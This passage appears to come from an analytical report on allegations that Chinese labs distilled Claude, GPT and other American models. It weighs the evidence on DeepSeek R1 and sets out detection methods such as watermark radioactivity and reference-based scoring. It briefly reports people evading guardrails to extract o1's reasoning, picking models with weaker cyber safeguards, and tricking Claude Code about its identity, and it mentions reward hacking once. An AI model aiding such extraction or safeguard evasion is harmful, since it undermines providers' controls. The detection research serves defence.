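| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
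| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match any OpenAI product name. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini and nano in April 2025, so at least the nano model probably also came too late for R1.

The agencies do not explain the dates in their section on DeepSeek. They may have used "R1" and "V3" for whole series of models. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May and V3.1 in August, and any of these could have drawn on some of the later American models. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property to Train its Own Models* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, mentions that some developers separately accused DeepSeek at the time of using Gemini for the updated R1, which would fit the two Gemini previews on the list.

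This reading does not resolve everything, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so the period the agencies gave would have to be at least three months too short. Perhaps they combined a list of every model DeepSeek had used with the dates of an earlier campaign, but that is a guess. Engadget's summary said that DeepSeek had used various Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train models including R1, which it described as released in early 2025. The original R1 could not have been trained on any of the Claude or Gemini models on the list, because none of them was available yet.

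The list also leaves out o1, the OpenAI reasoning model at the centre of the suspicions in January 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to train R1. GPT-4o did far worse than R1 on AIME 2024, so R1 could not have learned to solve those problems by imitating GPT-4o. GPT-4o could still have helped with writing, answering questions or legal work, which are among the skills the agencies say DeepSeek extracted. The agencies may have intelligence about R1 that they cannot publish, but their list provides very little support for the claim that R1 learned to reason from American models.

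### What DeepSeek could have copied from o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, so DeepSeek had about four months to use o1 before releasing R1. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, DeepSeek could not simply save them and fine-tune on them.

DeepSeek could have used o1's visible responses. Nolan suggests that the step-by-step explanations in them might have been enough to help train a rival reasoning model. DeepSeek could also have asked o1 to expand on its visible summaries, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did with o1-mini that autumn. OpenAI went further, telling the House committee that DeepSeek employees got round the guardrails to extract reasoning. Without a sample of the extracted text, outsiders can't tell whether it was o1's actual traces or text that o1 wrote to resemble them.

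Even without the reasoning, o1's final answers would have been useful for reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek had good problems without published solutions, it could have used o1's answers to grade R1's attempts. R1 would then have learned from its own attempts, and DeepSeek could truthfully say that it had not copied o1's reasoning. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek did this, but because it was possible, a denial about reasoning examples does not rule out every way of benefiting from a teacher model.

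On the other hand, DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1-Zero reached most of R1's mathematical ability without any example solutions at all. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and software gave each attempt a reward for a correct answer and for the required format. The training then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

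Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages that attempt. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format, and the four correct ones earn 1 point each while the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The model therefore becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempts, without needing examples of correct reasoning to imitate.

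Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, less than 2 points below the finished R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Much of the later work on R1 therefore went into making its reasoning readable and the model useful for other tasks. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, OpenAI's traces were not necessary for R1's performance in mathematics. DeepSeek is the accused company, but other laboratories can test its method, and Tunstall thought their attempts supported its account.

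### What 150,000 exchanges could contribute

Anthropic's count of 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek is small compared with some of the quantities in R1's training, but that many exchanges would contribute substantially in other roles. The comparison below uses DeepSeek's published numbers for each stage and generously assumes that every exchange produced one usable example or grade.

| Stage of R1's training | What DeepSeek reports using | What 150,000 exchanges would amount to |
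|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | Far more than the whole set |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 512 attempts per step, marked by software | Grades for 293 steps |
| Main fine-tuning | About 800,000 examples | At most 19% of the set |
| Final reinforcement learning | A reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses | Two judgements on every pair |

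The 19% is an upper limit, because filtering would discard some responses and many of the exchanges were grading tasks. The reasoning examples for this stage also came from DeepSeek's own partly trained model, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The share would be even smaller for V3, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 1.5 million examples, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study.

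However, the number of examples is a poor guide to their value. In the s1 project, training on 1,000 reasoning traces doubled a student model's AIME score. A few thousand good traces at the start of training could have given R1 a readable style of reasoning, which reinforcement learning then improved.

Grading could matter even more. DeepSeek used a reward model to train R1 to be helpful, and says it trained that reward model on V3's judgements, with V3 comparing each pair of responses four times. Claude could have made those judgements instead, perhaps better. DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and code because long training with them led to reward hacking. Claude's grades would therefore have affected R1's general usefulness much more than its ability to solve hard problems.

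The exchanges may have taken place after R1's release, although all of the above assumes they came before it. The earliest Claude model that the three agencies connect with DeepSeek is Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1. If the agencies and Anthropic are describing the same campaign, the 150,000 exchanges could have contributed only to DeepSeek's later models, not to the original R1.

### Collecting, training and performance

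The evidence that DeepSeek's staff collected outputs from American models is good. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported it from their own records, and both linked accounts to DeepSeek employees. Both companies compete with DeepSeek and have withheld the records, so some doubt is reasonable. But DeepSeek's published replies are about what it trained on, and in them it does not dispute that employees used these accounts.

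DeepSeek likely trained some of its later models on the outputs of American models, but it is uncertain whether it did so for the original R1. The prompts Anthropic describes would produce reasoning traces and grades, both of which can be used for training, and a company that only wanted to compare its models with Claude would have little reason to hide a large collection effort. For R1, the public evidence consists of OpenAI's statements to the House committee and DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples, and neither company has published records or data to support its account. The three agencies say plainly that DeepSeek used American outputs for R1, but most of the models they name came out too late to have been used for it.

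The claim that distillation explains R1's performance has the weakest support. The agencies infer that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese companies' development from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those reflect how much effort the companies put into collecting outputs, which is a poor measure of how much their models gained. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek, rather than an American company, was the first to deploy a model replicating its o-series. That is some evidence for the claim, but DeepSeek could also have been first because it found a good method quickly, and R1-Zero's results are evidence that it did.

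OpenAI's models may still have helped DeepSeek in a way that involved no DeepSeek accounts. DeepSeek says reinforcement learning worked on V3's base model partly because the pretraining data contained so much worked reasoning that the model could produce plausible attempts from the start. Some of that text may be output from OpenAI's models that users posted online. Measuring its contribution would require removing the AI-generated answers from the data and pretraining the base model again.

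## The wider campaigns reported in 2026

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were a small part of what Anthropic reported in February 2026. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, a Shanghai company, and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that these campaigns had lasted from weeks to months. In June Anthropic sent two US senators a larger count for Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September it published counts for five companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also named StepFun, another Shanghai company, and Lawfare notes that Google had reported a campaign against its Gemini models. The accusers say the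 Chinese developers mostly reached the American models through resellers and accounts opened under false identities.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Abilities sought | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | – | Programming by agents, tool use | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Anthropic, February |
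| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, reasoning by agents | Anthropic's June letter, in Euronext |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two groups | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, September |
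| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces, cyber skills | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | Coding | Anthropic, September |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | – | – | Coding, agents | NSA, CISA and FBI |
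| Not named | Reported February 2026 | 100,000 queries to Gemini | – | – | Google, in Lawfare |

The five counts from September add up to about 190 million exchanges. This total excludes the 28.8 million that Anthropic reported for Alibaba in June, because the June and September counts both cover all of May and the first days of June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, gives a total of only 44.8 million because it uses the February and June figures. It also warns that the figures are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

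Anthropic's September count for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, is far higher than its June count, which works out at about 640,000 a day. Even if the September count includes every exchange in the June count, it leaves at least 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace, or Anthropic later linked much more traffic to the company. The 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million at list price, assuming 2,000 output tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens.

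An exchange is also not the same as a training example. A coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, so one programming task can take dozens of exchanges. The exchanges also served different purposes. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, but says most of them were used to clean up outputs Zhipu had already collected. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help build its own training software and study model architectures, but doesn't say how many exchanges this took.

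### MiniMax's switch to a newer Claude model

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore follow the work from data collection to the model's launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

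Anthropic presents the switch as an attempt to capture the new model's abilities. That is plausible, since a developer collecting training data would want the best model available and could switch by editing one setting. But a reseller's customers would also rush to a new model on the day of its release, and Anthropic later alleged that MiniMax owned a reseller. The switch by itself is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that the requests were repetitive, concentrated on a few skills, and timed to match MiniMax's public product plans.

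Anthropic did not name the new Claude model or the MiniMax model being trained. They could be Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and MiniMax's M2.5, released a week later, or Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and MiniMax's M2.1, released that December. If they were the February pair, MiniMax had about a week to collect Opus 4.6's answers and train on them. That is enough time for some fine-tuning, but most of M2.5's training must have happened earlier.

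The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop software, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. This use breaks Anthropic's access rules, but it produces software and not necessarily training data. Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have been for software development.

According to Anthropic's September report, MiniMax set up the reseller through a shell company, and it sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest customers' exchanges with the models for training. It is odd for a MiniMax business not to sell MiniMax's models, but the motive could also have been profit from reselling Claude. There is a market for such exchanges, since the Chinese company SenseTime bought some from data vendors, according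 to the same report.

### Moonshot's customers and Kimi K3

Moonshot allegedly collected some of its data from its own customers. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Forwarding real requests would have given Moonshot good prompts as well as answers, and Lambert considers good prompts scarcer. It would also have exposed customers' data to another company, and Anthropic says the requests included internal code and live passwords from major Chinese companies.

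Customers could partly check this allegation because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. A customer who saved the answers could calculate the probability that the published model would produce them. Very low probabilities would suggest that another model wrote the answers, although Moonshot might instead have been serving an unpublished version of Kimi.

Xiaomi allegedly answered its users with its own MiMo models, then replayed their saved conversations through Claude to make training data. Most of the traffic to Claude began as a free trial of one model was ending, so Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended the trial to gather more conversations. Companies offer free trials for many reasons, so the timing is only suggestive.

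The US government has made a more serious claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released on 16 July 2026. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a post reproduced by PC Watch that the government had information Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in September, saying Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data". Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026).

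Anthropic's September report gives the government's claim little support. It says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older line of models, and that only one misuse case in the report involved Fable or the related Mythos models. It does not identify that case, but the only developer it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu. The government may have other evidence, such as from a cloud provider or an intelligence source. Fable 5's outputs could have entered only the last part of K3's training, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, about five weeks before K3 came out.

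### Alibaba and Zhipu

According to Anthropic, each of Alibaba's requests included an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. Alibaba saved the results as examples for supervised fine-tuning and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one large group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

Anthropic thus claims to know both that Alibaba collected the outputs and what it did with them. It does not explain how it knows, but Alibaba had Claude help develop its training systems, and SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Developers who use Claude this way show Anthropic their code and plans. If this is how Anthropic knows, its evidence that these companies trained on Claude's outputs is much stronger than any published evidence about the original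 DeepSeek R1.

As part of its campaign, Zhipu tried to acquire cyber skills before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. Its researchers used public collections of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. They then had another American company's best model solve the challenges, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its work. Zhipu had first tried Fable, but Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results and that Zhipu's employees chose the other two models because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

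Anthropic does not name the other company. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the three agencies accused Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from Claude Opus by mid-2026. The two accounts are consistent, but they may not be independent, because the agencies could have got their information from the companies.

### How the accusers identified the companies

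Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, technical information sent with requests, shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods.

These clues differ in strength. A match with named employees is hard to explain innocently. A burst of traffic before a launch could be a coincidence, because Chinese developers release new models so often. A shared network address or payment method shows that one organisation runs a group of accounts, but that organisation may be a reseller with many customers. In February, Anthropic found a reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests. In September, it reported that some accounts in Alibaba's second group also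 carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

To count Alibaba's exchanges correctly, Anthropic therefore had to sort individual requests, not just accounts. It has not published its method or its error rate. If it wrongly assigned 5% of the 151 million exchanges, for example, 7.5 million would have come from someone else, more than twice Zhipu's total. Alibaba's campaign would still be by far the largest.

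Outsiders cannot see the requests, but they can check the accusations against public facts about the models, and some details do not fit:

- The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model in late 2025. MiniMax released M2 in October and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the agencies must mean a later version of M2.
- Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same image generator.
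- The same list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moonshot would not have needed to evade any access controls to train on its outputs.
- Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5. Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 model in February 2026, before the periods that Anthropic counted, so those exchanges could have helped only later models.

These problems do not disprove the campaigns, but they show that the accusers are less careful about which model a company trained on which outputs. That part of the accusation matters most for judging how much the company gained.

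### What Chinese researchers publish openly

Chinese documents provide evidence independent of the accusers' records. The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese records, published in The Straits Times, found that distillation has spread from university experiments to ordinary industrial work. Companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems. The researchers used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

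An earlier Reuters review, reported by Military Times in July, covered more than 80 papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. Researchers in a Chinese military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, but the finished model could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a model that classifies social media posts.

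Readers can see from these papers what the researchers did, which nobody can do with Anthropic's counts. But most of the projects used modest teacher models to train small models for specific tasks. The papers show that distilling American models is common and that many Chinese researchers see no need to hide it, but they provide much less evidence about whether China's leading models, such as Kimi K3, depend on distillation.

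### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI development

The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, while people close to Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Klein, speaking for Anthropic, was more modest than the agencies, telling Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not precisely quantify them.

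Independent analysts mostly agree with the people close to the developers. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert concludes that any unauthorised distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He attributes the model mainly to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. His evidence is that K3 ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, behind only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the models Moonshot is accused of distilling were therefore weaker than K3, so imitation alone is unlikely to explain its rank. Those models could still have contributed more by grading K3's attempts or writing tasks for it.

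Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks Chinese developers are not doing anything fundamentally different from Western ones. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that losing access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data. Anthropic's figures complicate the second point, since Alibaba, one of the largest groups, had by far the highest request count. But Alibaba could also afford the most requests, and using Claude heavily does not prove that it needed to.

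Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models do not settle the matter. SCSP estimated the gap from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 points by November 2025. A later comparison between Fable 5 and K3 gives a gap of 5 points.

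Most of the narrowing thus came before January 2025, while the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. Earlier distillation could have contributed, because Chinese developers had access to ChatGPT's outputs well before then. But if distillation were the main cause, the gap probably would not have grown during 2025, when the agencies say several of these companies were distilling. The gap's fall to 5 points by mid-2026, when the reported campaigns were largest, fits the agencies' view better. These changes in the gap depend on a few models, and SCSP itself says that one cannot tell from the test results which gains came from Chinese engineering and which from distillation.

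Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios. This suggests a better test than comparing past scores, which is to watch how Chinese progress changes if providers cut off most access. If the agencies are right, progress should slow sharply and stay slow, whereas Interconnected expects a brief setback.

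None of the six companies named by the agencies answered requests for comment on the advisory, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, as The Next Web reports. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation against Moonshot and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry's argument is a defense of distillation in general, not a response to the charge that companies used false accounts.

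Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to stress the problem. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links the dispute to whether investors can expect the company to keep its lead over Chinese competitors. In the June letter, Anthropic also asked Congress to restrict China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust law so that American developers could share information about distillation, according to RANE's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of More Distillation Attacks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries to train Claude. The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint less sympathetic but does not affect whether its counts are accurate.

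The interest in export controls is more relevant to how important distillation is. Opponents of the controls can point to strong Chinese models as proof that restricting chips does not work. Anthropic replies that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, so the controls may be working better than they appear to. This argument holds only if distillation is important as well as common, and Anthropic's account records are evidence only that it is common.

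## How a teacher can be traced in a finished model

Account records can show what a company collected, but not what it trained on. The finished model sometimes provides evidence of what it was trained on, because training on a teacher's outputs changes a student in small, measurable ways. This evidence is stronger if the student's weights are public, because anyone can then calculate the probability the student gives to any text. It is also stronger if the provider secretly marked its outputs before selling them, because it can then look for the mark in the student.

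### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

In December 2024, DeepSeek's new V3 model claimed to be ChatGPT in five of eight tests by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, according to Neowin's *deepseek v3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be chatgpt*. This is weak evidence of copying, because a base model continues text the way its pretraining data usually does, and on the public web the question "What model are you?" is often followed by an answer from ChatGPT. A model may therefore call itself ChatGPT unless its developer trains it to give its own name.

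Many models misidentify themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this mistake in 7 of 27 models, and it cites reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, including models from the French company Mistral and from Ai2, which openly uses other companies' models as teachers.

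Li and colleagues attributed the identity confusion to hallucination, because the affected models' answers differed statistically from those of other models. This makes it unlikely that any affected model was ChatGPT under another name, but a company could still have trained its own base model on some of ChatGPT's answers.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to get models to misidentify themselves. By their strict measure, V3 did so in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in 21% of attempts as a base model and in none after Alibaba trained it to follow instructions. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so in 29%. These results fit the explanation that the confusion comes largely from pretraining text and that later training can remove it.

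A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been distilled from another. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it mostly named Microsoft as its developer. They also found that 32% of the false identities given by Alibaba's Qwen-Max involved Claude. This is harder to explain by web text, because Claude's conversations are probably much rarer online than ChatGPT's.

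### Similarity of style

Copyleaks (2025), a company that sells text-analysis software, announced that 74.2% of R1's texts matched OpenAI's style. It used three classifiers and studied texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, according to Tech.co's *Study*. None of these models comes from a Chinese developer, so the comparison cannot show whether R1 writes even more like Qwen. The 74.2% is a share of R1's outputs, not of its training data. AI Aware, another detection vendor, got similar results for Qwen-2.5 and WizardLM-2 and suggested that repeated distillation may be making most good models write alike.

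Lee and colleagues had another language model rate the similarity of two models' answers from 1 to 5. For similarity to GPT-4o, V3 scored 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63. Phi-4 scored 4.05, less than V3, even though it is known to have been trained on GPT outputs. Their results for reasoning models on mathematical problems include models known to have been trained on R1's outputs, which provide a useful check on the method.

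| Model | Similarity to o1-preview | Similarity to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4.68 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking model | 4.43 | – |
| R1's 70-billion-parameter student | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| R1's 32-billion-parameter student | 3.65 | 3.77 |

Both students learned mainly from R1's outputs, but they resembled R1 barely more than they resembled o1-preview. R1's high similarity to o1-preview is therefore poor evidence that R1 learned from an OpenAI model. Strong models may write similar solutions to the same mathematical problem.

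A student model's grammar may reveal more about its teacher than its wording does. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that students copied their teachers' preferred patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, while shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher. Their method chooses the teacher from a fixed list of candidates. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), which traces individual sentences in a student's reasoning, claims to identify the true teacher only "to some extent".

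### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by measuring how a model has changed. They take an earlier version of the student and calculate how well each version predicts a candidate teacher's outputs. The candidate's score is

$$\text{score}=\ell_{\text{earlier}}-\ell_{\text{student}}$$

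where $\ell$ is the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Suppose the loss on teacher A's outputs falls from 0.62 to 0.60 and the loss on teacher B's falls from 1.20 to 0.90. The student still predicts A's text better, perhaps because A writes simply, but B's score is 0.30 against A's 0.02, so B is the likelier teacher.

The researchers tested this on seven models with a known teacher: the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the version of the s1 student trained on R1's traces. R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers for all seven. In separate experiments with students they trained themselves, 32 examples from a teacher were enough to identify it.

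Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher is harder. When the researchers set the threshold using other students of R1, they detected R1 in six of the seven models, and they named no other candidate when they removed R1 from the list. But when they set the threshold without any students of the true teacher and then removed that teacher from the list, they wrongly named another model as the teacher for 5 of 19 students. That error rate is too high for the method to support a serious charge by itself.

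The method also depends on reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven students. An outsider therefore cannot test reliably for a teacher whose provider hides the traces, though the provider could run the test itself.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to disputed cases. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1 ranked first by a wide margin, and R1 was released between the preview of QwQ-32B and its final version. R1 is an open-weight model, so training on its outputs would not require evading access controls. For R1, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. This gives only limited support to OpenAI's accusation, because the earlier version in the comparison was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model. The score therefore includes the effect of everything DeepSeek changed in between, such as newer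 web data and training in reasoning, which could make R1 better at predicting any reasoning model's text. The researchers call these results preliminary.

They also found that o1 and o3 use unusual typographic characters more often than other models do, and that students trained on o1's outputs acquire this tendency. One of Google's Gemma models, which they did not expect to be a student of o1, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They regard the pattern as a cue rather than proof that a model was trained on o1's outputs.

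### Watermarks that a student inherits

A provider can make tracing more reliable by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. The best-known scheme was published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023. Before the model writes each token, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a pseudo-random part of the vocabulary, often a quarter or a half, as "green". The software adds a fixed bonus to the raw score of every green token, which makes the model more likely to choose one.

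Suppose a teacher completing "The vehicle outside is a" gives "car" a probability of 0.70, "van" 0.29 and "tram" 0.01. If only "van" is green and the bonus is 3, the weight of "van" grows by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and its probability rises to 0.89. "Van" is still a sensible word here, and the green list changes with the preceding tokens, so no word becomes suspiciously common overall. Where one token already has nearly all the probability, as often happens in code, the bonus changes little and the watermark is weaker.

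Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and $G$ of $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, 10,000 tokens of unwatermarked text should contain about 5,000 green ones. If there are 5,400, $z=(5{,}400-5{,}000)/\sqrt{2{,}500}=400/50=8$. The p-value, which is the chance of an excess at least this large in unwatermarked text, is less than one in a quadrillion.

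A student trained on watermarked text also produces green tokens more often than chance, because training raises the probability of whatever the teacher wrote. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. The inherited bias is usually much weaker than the original. If only 50.5% of the student's tokens are green, 10,000 tokens give a z of 1, and a z of 8 takes 640,000 tokens.

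The tokens needed for such a test are easy to get. Sander and colleagues tested students through an API by generating about 1.5 million tokens and scoring 600,000 of them, which would cost $30 at $20 per million generated. With public weights, they needed only 225,000 tokens and no new text, because they could read the student's predictions directly.

The tester must count a repeated green phrase only once and exclude any text the student copied from a watermarked prompt, because repeating or copying a phrase adds no evidence about the student's training. In tests through an API, Sander and colleagues first counted each combination of tokens only once but did not exclude those copied from the prompts. Students that had not been trained on watermarked text then gave average p-values below 10⁻³⁰. When the researchers also excluded the copied combinations, the average was 0.42, close to the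 0.5 expected by chance.

### How the trace weakens

Sander and colleagues had one of Meta's Llama 2 models write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, then trained an older Llama model on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text. The smallest share they could detect depended on what the provider knew about the student's training data.

| What the provider has | Student's weights are public | Student is available only through an API |
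|---|---|---|
| Copies of the outputs used for training | 1% watermarked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% watermarked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No record of which outputs were used | 5% watermarked: p below 10⁻⁵ | 10% watermarked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

The alleged campaigns could have reached these shares. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could have made up at most 19% of the main fine-tuning set for R1. But the experiment used a small student model and tested it right after fine-tuning, whereas a commercial developer would do much more training after that step.

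Further training weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student a second time, on a public set of human-written conversations, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence, but they tried only one extra round. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training can weaken the inherited watermark or remove it. Two of these researchers were affiliated with Zhipu, which Anthropic later accused of distilling Claude.

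The design of the watermark matters just as much. If the green list depends on more of the preceding tokens, each combination appears less often in the training data and the student learns it less well. Pan and colleagues tested a million tokens from students of a watermarked teacher. With Kirchenbauer's scheme, the trace was clear when the list depended on two preceding tokens (p about 10⁻²³) and undetectable when it depended on three. With Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the trace was undetectable even with two.

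Google has built a text watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbots. Pan and colleagues call it the first text watermark in production. It identifies Gemini's own writing, but it may not carry over to a student model trained on that writing. That would depend on Google's settings and on whether the API also adds the watermark.

### Fingerprints designed to survive distillation

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted a method for making outputs less useful as training data so that it leaves a stronger trace instead. The provider uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the unknown student. If the stand-in gives token $t$ a probability $q_t$, and the green tokens together have probability $L$, the adjustment to the teacher's score for that token is proportional to

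$$\Delta_t=\begin{cases}q_t(1-L) & \text{if } t \text{ is green}\\ -q_tL & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the stand-in gives "car", "van" and "tram" the same probabilities as the teacher did, and "van" and "tram" are green. Then $L$ is 0.30, and the adjustments are +0.203 for "van", +0.007 for "tram" and −0.21 for "car". An ordinary watermark would give "van" and "tram" the same bonus, whereas the new method mostly promotes "van", which a student is more likely to learn to write, and avoids pushing the teacher towards an implausible word.

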